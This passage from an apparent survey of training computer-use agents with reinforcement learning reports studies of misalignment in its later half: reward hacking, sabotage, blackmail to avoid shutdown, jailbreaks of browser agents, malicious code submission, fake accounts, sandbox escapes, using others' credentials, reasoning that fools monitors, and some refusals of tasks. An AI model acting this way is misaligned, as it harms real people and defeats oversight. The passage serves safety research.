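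1. It fine-tunes a vision-language model so that the model's internal features capture the differences between phone screens that matter for acting.
2. It freezes that model and trains a small network on top to estimate $Q$, the value of each action.
3. When the agent is in use, the policy proposes several actions and the agent takes the one with the highest estimate.

Digi-Q improved on earlier offline methods by 21.2% on Android in the Wild. Freezing the large model also preserves its ability to read screens, which further training can damage.

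The main danger is that the value network has to estimate the value of actions that don't appear in the recordings. Suppose eight possible taps are all worth 0.5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be too high or too low. The highest of the eight will be above 0.5 in 255 cases out of 256. Ordinary Q-learning then uses this inflated estimate as the target for the previous step, so the error spreads to earlier steps. In a live environment, the agent would correct the error by trying the tap. Offline methods can't do this, so they need other ways to limit overestimation. Conservative Q-learning lowers the estimates for actions missing from the data, and implicit Q-learning avoids estimating them. Digi-Q uses variants of both.

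ComputerRL trains agents online to use desktop computers. At each step, the agent can either click and type or call a programming interface, for instance to read a file directly instead of opening a file browser. These calls shorten trajectories, so the agent spends less time waiting and has fewer chances to make a mistake. During long training, the policy's attempts tend to become too similar, leaving few differences for GRPO to compare. ComputerRL therefore alternates reinforcement learning with rounds of SFT, a scheme called Entropulse.

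ByteDance's UI-TARS series, which reached UI-TARS-2 in September 2025, uses SFT followed by reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues report 42.5% on OSWorld for the series. They also explain that when every attempt in a batch fails, the system adds some past successes from a buffer, so that the group has mixed rewards and GRPO can make an update. A variant called ARPO scored 20.4% on OSWorld, compared with 15.6% after SFT alone. Hu and colleagues list this work under offline methods, but adding past successes to failed batches only makes sense if the agent is making new attempts.

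UI-S1 is semi-online: the policy works through a recorded trajectory but chooses its own action at each step. If the action departs from the recording, a "patch module" corrects it so that the attempt can continue. For example, if the recording shows someone opening the list of hotel bookings and the agent clicks "Help" instead, the module corrects the click to match the recording, so the next stored screen still fits. Training then combines two advantages, one for the step and one for the whole attempt.

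This is as fast as offline training, and the agent gets practice at continuing a long task. But the agent never sees the help page, so it can't learn how to get back from there. DigiRL, which trains offline on phone recordings and then online, gives the agent this experience. It reached 67.2% on Android in the Wild.

### Asynchronous rollouts and stale policies

Online training wastes a lot of computing time if every machine has to wait for the slowest attempt. Suppose eight machines each run one attempt, and seven finish in a minute while the eighth takes ten. Seven machines then sit idle for nine minutes each, which is 63 of the 80 machine-minutes, or 79%.

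Asynchronous systems avoid this by letting rollout workers keep producing trajectories while trainers update the policy whenever they have enough data. Hu and colleagues report that AReaL, a widely cited asynchronous system, trained three times as fast as synchronous systems.

The drawback is that the data goes stale. A rollout may start under version 10 of the policy and reach the trainer when the policy is at version 14, so it may contain mistakes that the current policy no longer makes. PPO's probability ratio corrects for part of the mismatch between versions, but clipping then discards much of the data.

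Zhang and colleagues describe several remedies for staleness. AReaL uses a version of PPO that accounts for it, while Periodic Asynchrony times its updates so that the data always comes from the current policy. PACE drops trajectories based on both how many updates have passed and how much the policy's probabilities have changed. This matters for agents because a rule based only on the number of updates would discard mostly long tasks.

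Short tasks can also crowd out long ones by finishing sooner. If half the workers run one-minute tasks and half run ten-minute tasks, 10 of every 11 finished attempts are short. Apriel-Reasoner, a reasoning project, counts finished attempts and adjusts which tasks it starts.

The same problems arise when training reasoning models, because some chains of thought are far longer than others. Asynchronous training is therefore one area where methods for static generation and for agents have developed together.

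### Learned world models

Developers can also replace a slow environment with a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the interface will do next. Hu and colleagues describe three examples. DynaWeb lets an agent practise on web pages that a model predicts. DreamGym describes each state in text and works out the next one by reasoning from similar real trajectories. UI-Simulator uses a language model to predict the result of an action without rendering the interface.

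A world model's mistakes add up over a long task, as an agent's do. It may also leave out the rare events that an agent most needs to practise. A model trained mostly on successful cancellations could predict a success message after every click on "Confirm", and an agent trained on it would never learn to check whether the cancellation went through. Hu and colleagues describe CAPTCHAs, changing advertisements and network failures as hard to predict.

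A policy can also learn to exploit a simulator. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment that trained agents repeatedly against one frozen simulator. The agents' training rewards rose while their performance on held-out tests fell. Varying the simulator's responses or training several simulators alongside the agent reduced the problem. Another method, WMRL, continues to collect a few real runs and uses them to correct the bias in the simulated rewards. World models can therefore reduce the need for real experience, but developers still need some to find out where the models are wrong.

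### Finding something new to learn from

More rollouts don't help if they all fail in the same way. Raising the temperature, which makes the choice of tokens more random, often produces only superficial variety. For example, a phone agent may tap different points on the same button.

Strategy-Guided Exploration, proposed by Szot and colleagues, varies the plan instead. Before each action, the model writes a short strategy, such as using the search box, at a high temperature, then writes the action at a lower one. In a later attempt, the model sometimes receives a failed strategy with an instruction to criticise it and try something else.

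On a set of multi-turn coding problems, the untrained model solved 69% at least once in 2,048 tries. The best ordinary reinforcement learning method finished at a 64% success rate, and Strategy-Guided Exploration reached 73%. This is some of the better evidence that training can teach a model to solve new problems. As with the pass@256 results, though, the untrained model might have solved some of those problems with more tries.

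*State2State* takes its practice goals from the environment. A program first takes random valid actions and records the states it reaches. It replays each route three times and keeps only the states it reaches every time. The agent then trains with GRPO to reach these states, earning a reward of 1 for an exact match, before it starts on ordinary tasks.

| Model and benchmark | Ordinary RL | Practice goals, then ordinary RL |
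|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ALFWorld | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, ScienceWorld | 49.6% | 55.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ALFWorld | 92.4% | 97.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceWorld | 52.1% | 56.0% |

The second method also uses more training, which may account for part of the gain. On its own, the practice stage lowered the smaller model's score on ScienceWorld from 23.6% to 21.0%. This stage also requires an environment that developers can reset exactly and where random actions do no harm. On a real travel site, the exploring program would book and cancel rooms.

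### What transfers between environments

If experience is this expensive, it matters how much of it is useful elsewhere. In *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with GRPO in one text environment at a time and tested them in five. They used AgentGym-RL, a framework for training agents over many turns. The environments were WebShop, TextCraft, ALFWorld, BabyAI and SearchQA, in which the agent answers questions with a search engine. These are the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model:

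| Trained on | WebShop | SearchQA | TextCraft | ALFWorld | BabyAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.6 | 31.2 | 33.6 | 26.6 | 67.0 |
| WebShop | 86.5 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 24.1 | 79.2 |
| SearchQA | 47.1 | 46.1 | 35.3 | 16.8 | 80.3 |
| TextCraft | 38.3 | 32.2 | 80.9 | 31.5 | 78.0 |
| ALFWorld | 34.3 | 29.6 | 36.1 | 92.0 | 72.9 |
| BabyAI | 10.3 | 29.4 | 39.3 | 28.1 | 88.8 |

On average, training added 41 points in the environment the model practised in and 3.4 points in the others. The 3-billion-parameter model gained 51 points in its training environment and 3.3 in the others. But skills carried over well within one environment. Training only on easy shopping tasks raised the larger model's score on hard ones from 17.4 to 77.5.

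The exceptions suggest why. Training on SearchQA helped with WebShop, probably because both require good search queries. BabyAI lists the valid actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues found that an agent trained there came to depend on the list. In WebShop, which has no such list, the agent scored about a third as high as the untrained model.

Training in several environments one after another worked much better. A model trained on WebShop and then TextCraft scored 82.5 on TextCraft, slightly above the 80.9 from training on TextCraft alone, and lost only 0.2 points on WebShop. So one model may still be able to learn all five environments despite the low transfer, but agents need training in each kind. The gap between two interactive environments can be as wide as that between a static task and an interactive one.

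Transfer was much better in *PhantomEnvironments* (Kabra, Saravana Selvam and colleagues, 2026), which used fixed rules to generate fictional worlds, with templated articles about people and their relationships. Agents had to search the articles to answer questions such as "Who is the sister of the friend of Alice's parent?" The agents trained with GRPO on about 55,000 questions, with no real facts, and then took six tests of real search, scored by how closely the words of each answer matched the correct one. The average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 25.5 to 48.4.

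The team also trained models on the same number of questions about real Wikipedia articles. For the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, training on Wikipedia worked better on three tests based on the same 2018 version of Wikipedia, averaging 56.7 compared with 52.2 for training on the fictional worlds. Training on the fictional worlds worked better on newer tests. One pair of tests asks matching questions about real and invented facts, so a higher score on the real version suggests that the model is relying on memory. The gap was 8 points before training, 11 after training on Wikipedia and about zero after training on the fictional worlds.

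The better transfer is most likely because the agent used the same search command and answer format in training and testing, and only the facts changed. Part of the gain may also come from learning that format, since a small Llama, which had the lowest starting scores, improved the most in relative terms. Harder questions didn't always help. When Kabra and colleagues added details such as a person's unusual hobby, agents learned to paste the whole question into the search box. The rare detail led them to the right article, so they never learned to break a question into steps.

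### Text-only training compared with a sandbox

*Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the most direct comparison between static and interactive training, using the same general questions about documents for both. In text-only training, the model answered from documents in its prompt. In sandbox training, it had to find the relevant documents among the files on an isolated computer with a terminal and a file editor.

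They then tested the models with and without the sandbox in six areas, including mathematics, chemistry and following instructions. The averages below give each area equal weight. Fixing the software bugs in SWE-bench Verified always requires the sandbox.

| Model and test | Before training | After text-only RL | After sandbox RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, six areas, text only | 29.6 | 29.3 | 31.2 |
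| Qwen3-4B, six areas, in the sandbox | 26.1 | 28.4 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, SWE-bench Verified | 11.2 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, six areas, text only | 28.7 | 30.0 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, six areas, in the sandbox | 34.5 | 34.1 | 36.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, SWE-bench Verified | 45.0 | 47.6 | 48.0 |

The small model learned little about using a computer from text-only training. Before training, it acted aimlessly, averaging 24 turns per task, and sandbox training cut the average to seven. The larger model already used the sandbox well, and nearly all its improvement in the sandbox came from questions about long documents.

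On software bugs, the two kinds of training did about equally well. The gains are small, since 1.6 points on this benchmark is eight bugs out of 500, but they are some evidence that part of what a model learns in static training carries over. The training methods carry over better, because all three studies used outcome rewards and methods from work on single responses. Skills tied to a particular interface seem to carry over worst, whether the model learned them from static text or in another environment.

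Static data can also be made interactive. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues trained the small model by having it solve ordinary maths problems inside the sandbox. Its score on software bugs rose to 15.2%, higher than after the document questions and not far below the 17.4% it reached after training on software tasks.

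## Does alignment learned in conversation hold when the model acts?

Training an agent in one environment may do little to improve its performance in another, and alignment could be just as hard to transfer. Developers have taught models to behave well mostly through conversation, but an agent can do serious harm without writing anything objectionable.

### Three meanings of alignment

In the simplest sense, an aligned model gives the answers people prefer, which RLHF trains directly. "Aligned" can also mean that a model refuses harmful requests, such as one to cancel a stranger's hotel booking. For agents, it also has to cover restraint, meaning that the model stays within its limits while carrying out a legitimate task.

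Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the Porto booking, the site returns an error, and the agent finds a staff member's password in a shared document. Logging in with that password would let the agent cancel the booking. Nobody has made a harmful request, so the agent has nothing to refuse, and it could then report the cancellation in a polite, accurate message that labelers would like.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, includes restraint in its definition of alignment. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it lists "respecting the limits it has been given" as part of that definition. Models can seriously fail to show restraint even when no user wants harm. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Anthropic study that put models from across the industry in fictional dilemmas, where some blackmailed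 engineers to avoid being shut down.

### The argument that restraint is left to chance

The case for worrying about agents has four premises:

1. Preference training mostly uses single replies.
2. A model that writes a single reply has no chance to exceed its authority, so labelers can neither reward restraint nor penalise its absence.
3. What a model learns about harm in conversation doesn't reliably govern what it does during a long task.
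4. Training on tasks rewards finishing them, and sometimes rewards crossing a limit that the checker doesn't cover.

If all four are true, preference training teaches good answers and refusals, while restraint depends on how the training happens to generalise.

The premise about single replies fits the published training methods, from InstructGPT to DeepSeek-R1, and the main survey of agentic training does not cover value alignment. But the premise is becoming less accurate for the largest developers. Anthropic, for example, now trains its models on tasks designed to teach restraint.

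The claim that single replies can't teach restraint is too strong, because a reply can discuss actions. A labeler can prefer a reply that advises against using someone else's password, and the model may learn the principle from that. But it may still not apply the principle when it is halfway through a task and the password would help, so the argument depends mostly on the last two premises.

### Safety training that worked only in chat

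The most direct experiment is Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, November 2025). The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, through extra training documents or its prompt. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on real Anthropic coding environments that they knew were open to cheating.

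The model learned to cheat, as the team expected. It also started to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and pretend to be aligned, though it had not been rewarded for any of this. When it worked as a coding agent on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

The team then applied ordinary RLHF safety training with chat-style prompts. The model behaved well on chat-like evaluations but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. A developer who tested only conversations would have concluded that the training had worked.

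Three remedies were effective. The first two were preventing the model from cheating and using more varied prompts in safety training. The third, inoculation prompting, tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this setting. That single change to the prompt reduced misalignment by 75–90%, even though the model still cheated more than 99% of the time. This is likely because a model learns different things when it breaks a rule and when it does what its instructions allow.

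The team deliberately set up the cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is in released models. It does strongly support the premise that good behaviour in conversation may not extend to tasks. More varied safety training succeeded, which suggests that the weakness was more in the choice of prompts than in RLHF itself.

A 2026 Anthropic study, *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, connects reward hacking to cyberattacks. Qi, Wright and colleagues report that their starting model never carried out an unauthorised cyberattack before they trained it to reward hack. In a related test, Anthropic gave models a simulated hacking exercise in which they could get the answer only by attacking an outside company. None of eight production models did so, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 trained to reward hack attacked the company in 38% of runs (confidence interval about 26% to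 52%).

### The same model in a chat window and a browser

Refusal, which conversation is supposed to teach well, also weakens when a model acts. In *Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents*, Kumar, Lau and colleagues (2024) gave models harmful instructions in chat and again as agents controlling a browser. The models refused in chat but not as agents. After people reworded the requests, agents built on GPT-4o and o1-preview attempted 98 and 63 of the 100 harmful tasks. These two figures reflect both the rewording and the change of setting, so the comparison without rewording is better evidence of whether refusal carries over from chat to action.

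*OS-Harm* (Kuntz, Duzan and colleagues, 2025) tests refusal and restraint separately, using 150 tasks in OSWorld's desktop environment. In some tasks, the user asks for something harmful. In others, the agent reads material containing hostile instructions, or does an ordinary task in which it could cause harm by mistake. The leading models of the time carried out many of the harmful requests but only occasionally took unsafe actions on ordinary tasks.

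Both benchmarks tested models that are now old, so their figures are weak evidence of how often current agents refuse. But the results do call for one correction to the argument, because chat training doesn't fully ensure refusals either, at least once the model operates a browser or desktop.

### Asking a model and watching it act

A more recent comparison holds the situation fixed and changes only whether the model answers a question or continues its work. The comparison grew out of an accident during a hacking exercise that UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off.

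Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise, and it created fake accounts to press for approval. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

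In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the moment just before the model submitted the code. On long tasks, a model periodically replaces its history with a summary to save space. The team removed misleading words from that summary, such as "persona" for the maintainer, and added up to 16 clarifications. These suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the model was on the real internet.

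The team ran two tests from each edited summary. In one, Mythos 5 continued the task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the replies so nothing could reach the real internet. In the other, it answered direct questions about whether the attack was in scope and would harm anyone.

With about four clarifications, the model answered more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. Yet even with all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the team added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. The explicit prohibition usually worked, but with so few runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%.

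Five other models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI, and Mythos 5.1, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 from Anthropic) also often continued in situations where they answered that a real person would come to harm. Only Opus 5.5 never did. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent in the others. "Continuing" also includes preparing an attack, so not all of these runs ended in a harmful act.

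Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may generalise less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions. They couldn't test this because they didn't have the details of its training. Another possible cause is that a direct question makes the model consider harm. Depending on the model, 11% to 57% of the runs in which it attacked included at least some explicit reasoning about harm.

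That explanation is incomplete, because the further Mythos 5 went with the task, the more often it replied that the maintainer was simulated, though nothing it had found supported this. It often argued that a project containing instructions for an AI coding assistant must belong to a bot, although many human programmers use such assistants. Having the agent stop and answer the question before every risky step would therefore not be enough.

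Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 used them more than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain them. They call this "motivated reasoning", in which the model reaches whatever conclusion lets it finish the task.

### When nobody raises the question

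Anthropic had found four similar incidents of its own. In each, the prompt told a Claude model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In its September 2026 assessment, Anthropic describes two recurring problems: the models' reasoning about whether their surroundings were real was biased, and they pursued the task recklessly.

Mythos 5 was again the worst case. It uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly acted as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw each piece of evidence without the task's history were much more likely to read it as a sign of a real system. This suggests that a fresh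 copy of a model may judge a risky step better than the copy doing the task.

Claude Opus 4.7 failed differently, recognising that its target was a real company but assuming it had permission because the company's name nearly matched the fictional one in the exercise. It answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it had authorisation, but when asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model conceded every time that it didn't cover one.

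Anthropic replayed this run too, adding one piece of information at a time:

| Added information | Runs that touched the company's system | Runs that went beyond reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 21% |
| A record showing a business with years of history | 67% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access is not permitted | 23% | 2% |
| An instruction from the operator forbidding access | 0% | 0% |

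Opus 4.7 therefore showed restraint once someone had stated the limit, but it almost never looked for the limit on its own. When Anthropic reran the key moments without such hints, its reasoning included questions about ownership or permission only 1.5% of the time.

Conversation rarely tests this ability, because a person who asks "Are you allowed to do this?" has already pointed out what to consider. The agent with the staff password would probably answer that question correctly. During the task, however, it has to think of the question while focused mostly on the cancellation.

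In two of the incidents, the models tried to stop. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its task impossible and tried to abort it eight times. A fault in the test software kept the run going, and the model eventually broke into an outside system. An internal research model ended its attack when it identified its target as real. This may have been luck, because when Anthropic restarted the model from the same point, it stopped only about 5% of the time.

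Biased reasoning can also undermine oversight. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews finished transcripts, flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. Trajectory judges that rely on an agent's account of its own success have much the same weakness.

### Does training on tasks reward recklessness?

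Anthropic searched its reinforcement learning data for the origin of the biased reasoning. Classifiers flagged mild forms of it in roughly 2–4% of training episodes. In 42% of the flagged Mythos 5 episodes, the largest group, the model recognised that it was breaking a rule and reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for it.

The behavior closest to the incidents occurred during Mythos 5's training, in computer-use tasks with mock websites. Some tasks had a flaw that made the intended solution unavailable, and the model tried to finish them anyway. It guessed passwords, invented card details and reset other people's accounts. In one episode it paid for a ticket with a coworker's card, on the grounds that the site was only a sandbox. Such episodes made up about 0.025% of training.

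In the affected tasks, this behaviour fell from about 0.65% of episodes early in Mythos 5's training to 0.14% late in training. It should have become more common if the rewards had encouraged it. Opus 5 finished with a higher rate, 0.21%, yet took far fewer harmful actions than Mythos 5 in later tests. Anthropic found no single root cause and concluded that reinforcement learning doesn't obviously encourage biased reasoning.

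This counts against the simplest version of the premise about task rewards, but not every version. The measurements begin early in reinforcement learning, so they don't show how the model behaved before it. Anthropic still suspects that reward hacking explains most of the differences between its models in attempts to escape a sandbox.

Training on mock websites may teach a model to assume that any site it visits is simulated, even if reckless acts are never rewarded. That assumption is almost always right during training, and Anthropic suggests that its models may therefore lean towards it whenever they are unsure. Developers use simulated sites because mistakes there do no harm, but an agent that learns to treat every site as simulated becomes more dangerous on a real one.

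### Training agents to stop

The best evidence that developers can teach restraint comes from Anthropic's alignment environments. In one design, the developer adds a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, and rewards the model only if it accepts failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

GRPO's arithmetic shows the effect. Suppose seven of eight attempts at an impossible task stop honestly, while one gets past the obstacle and the checker accepts the result. With the usual reward, the cheating attempt gets an advantage of +2.65 and the honest ones get −0.38. Rewarding the honest stops instead reverses the signs, giving the honest attempts +0.38 and the cheating one −2.65.

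Anthropic had a few early environments of this kind when it trained Mythos 5, and it trained one version of the model with them and one without. The version without them, which was also penalized for unnecessary clarifying questions, scored slightly worse on alignment tests, but employees found it much more usable. There was also weak evidence that the environments made the model lazy. Anthropic released the version without them and now calls removing the environments a mistake.

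In a later experiment, Anthropic returned to a checkpoint from the middle of Mythos 5's training and continued from there with a wider range of alignment environments. It then ran 12 simulated scenarios five times each and had a model grade the bias in the reasoning from 1 (best) to 10:

| Model | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from the middle of training | 5.2 | 6 |
| Released Mythos 5 | 4.1 | 4 |
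| Same checkpoint, continued with more alignment environments | 2.8 | 2 |

The improvement over the checkpoint was about twice as large with the extra environments. The test measures reasoning in simulated scenarios, so it is indirect evidence about real-world actions. Even so, the result supports training on tasks as a remedy, as did the success of more varied safety training in the 2025 study.

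A model rewarded for stopping could learn to stop too soon, for example by giving up on the Porto booking at the first error message. Anthropic no longer thinks the environments did much to make Mythos 5 lazy, but mixing impossible tasks with solvable ones still seems a sensible precaution. Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to remain hard to eliminate in very large training runs. They recommend searching environments for exploits, monitoring training transcripts, and using inoculation prompting to limit the damage from any reward hacking they don't catch.

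### Are newer models better?

Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise. Anthropic tested its own models on a similar exercise, counting any severely harmful action, and on ordinary programming tasks that the model couldn't finish without leaving its sandbox. The table shows the percentage of runs in which the model misbehaved:

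| Model | AISI, malicious code | Anthropic, hacking exercise | Anthropic, sandbox escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | – | 27 | 70 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8 | 39 | 35 |
| Mythos 5 | 60 | 82 | 59 |
| Sonnet 5 | – | 12 | 26 |
| Opus 5 | 1 | 31 | 15 |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3 | 33 | 0 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32 | – | – |

Anthropic's models improved after Mythos 5, while the rate rose with each newer OpenAI model. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret because the model correctly wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. The two hacking exercises also give very different rates for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic counted more kinds of action, and its automated tester tried to provoke them.

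A low attack rate can reflect practical obstacles rather than restraint. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 stopped short of an attack, their reasoning mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might attack more often if attacking were easier.

The newer Claude models also mentioned that they might be in an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2% of runs. Models that suspect such a test generally don't attack, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't say how much of the decline reflects better alignment.

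Some of the improvement is probably real. In Anthropic's exercise, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they described their surroundings as fake in their reasoning, and even then less often than Mythos 5. But a model that suspects the website is fake can also suspect that someone is testing its conduct, and suspecting a test could explain the better behaviour.

These tests deliberately create difficult conditions, and Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. It also found no attempt in its four incidents to hide evidence or pursue goals beyond the assigned task. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It found no confirmed cases of sabotage, although some of the models often refused tasks.

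A model's good conduct in one kind of task is weak evidence that it will behave well in another. Sonnet 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 27% of hacking exercises, a third of Mythos 5's rate. But on ordinary programming tasks, it tried to leave its sandbox more often than any other model Anthropic tested.
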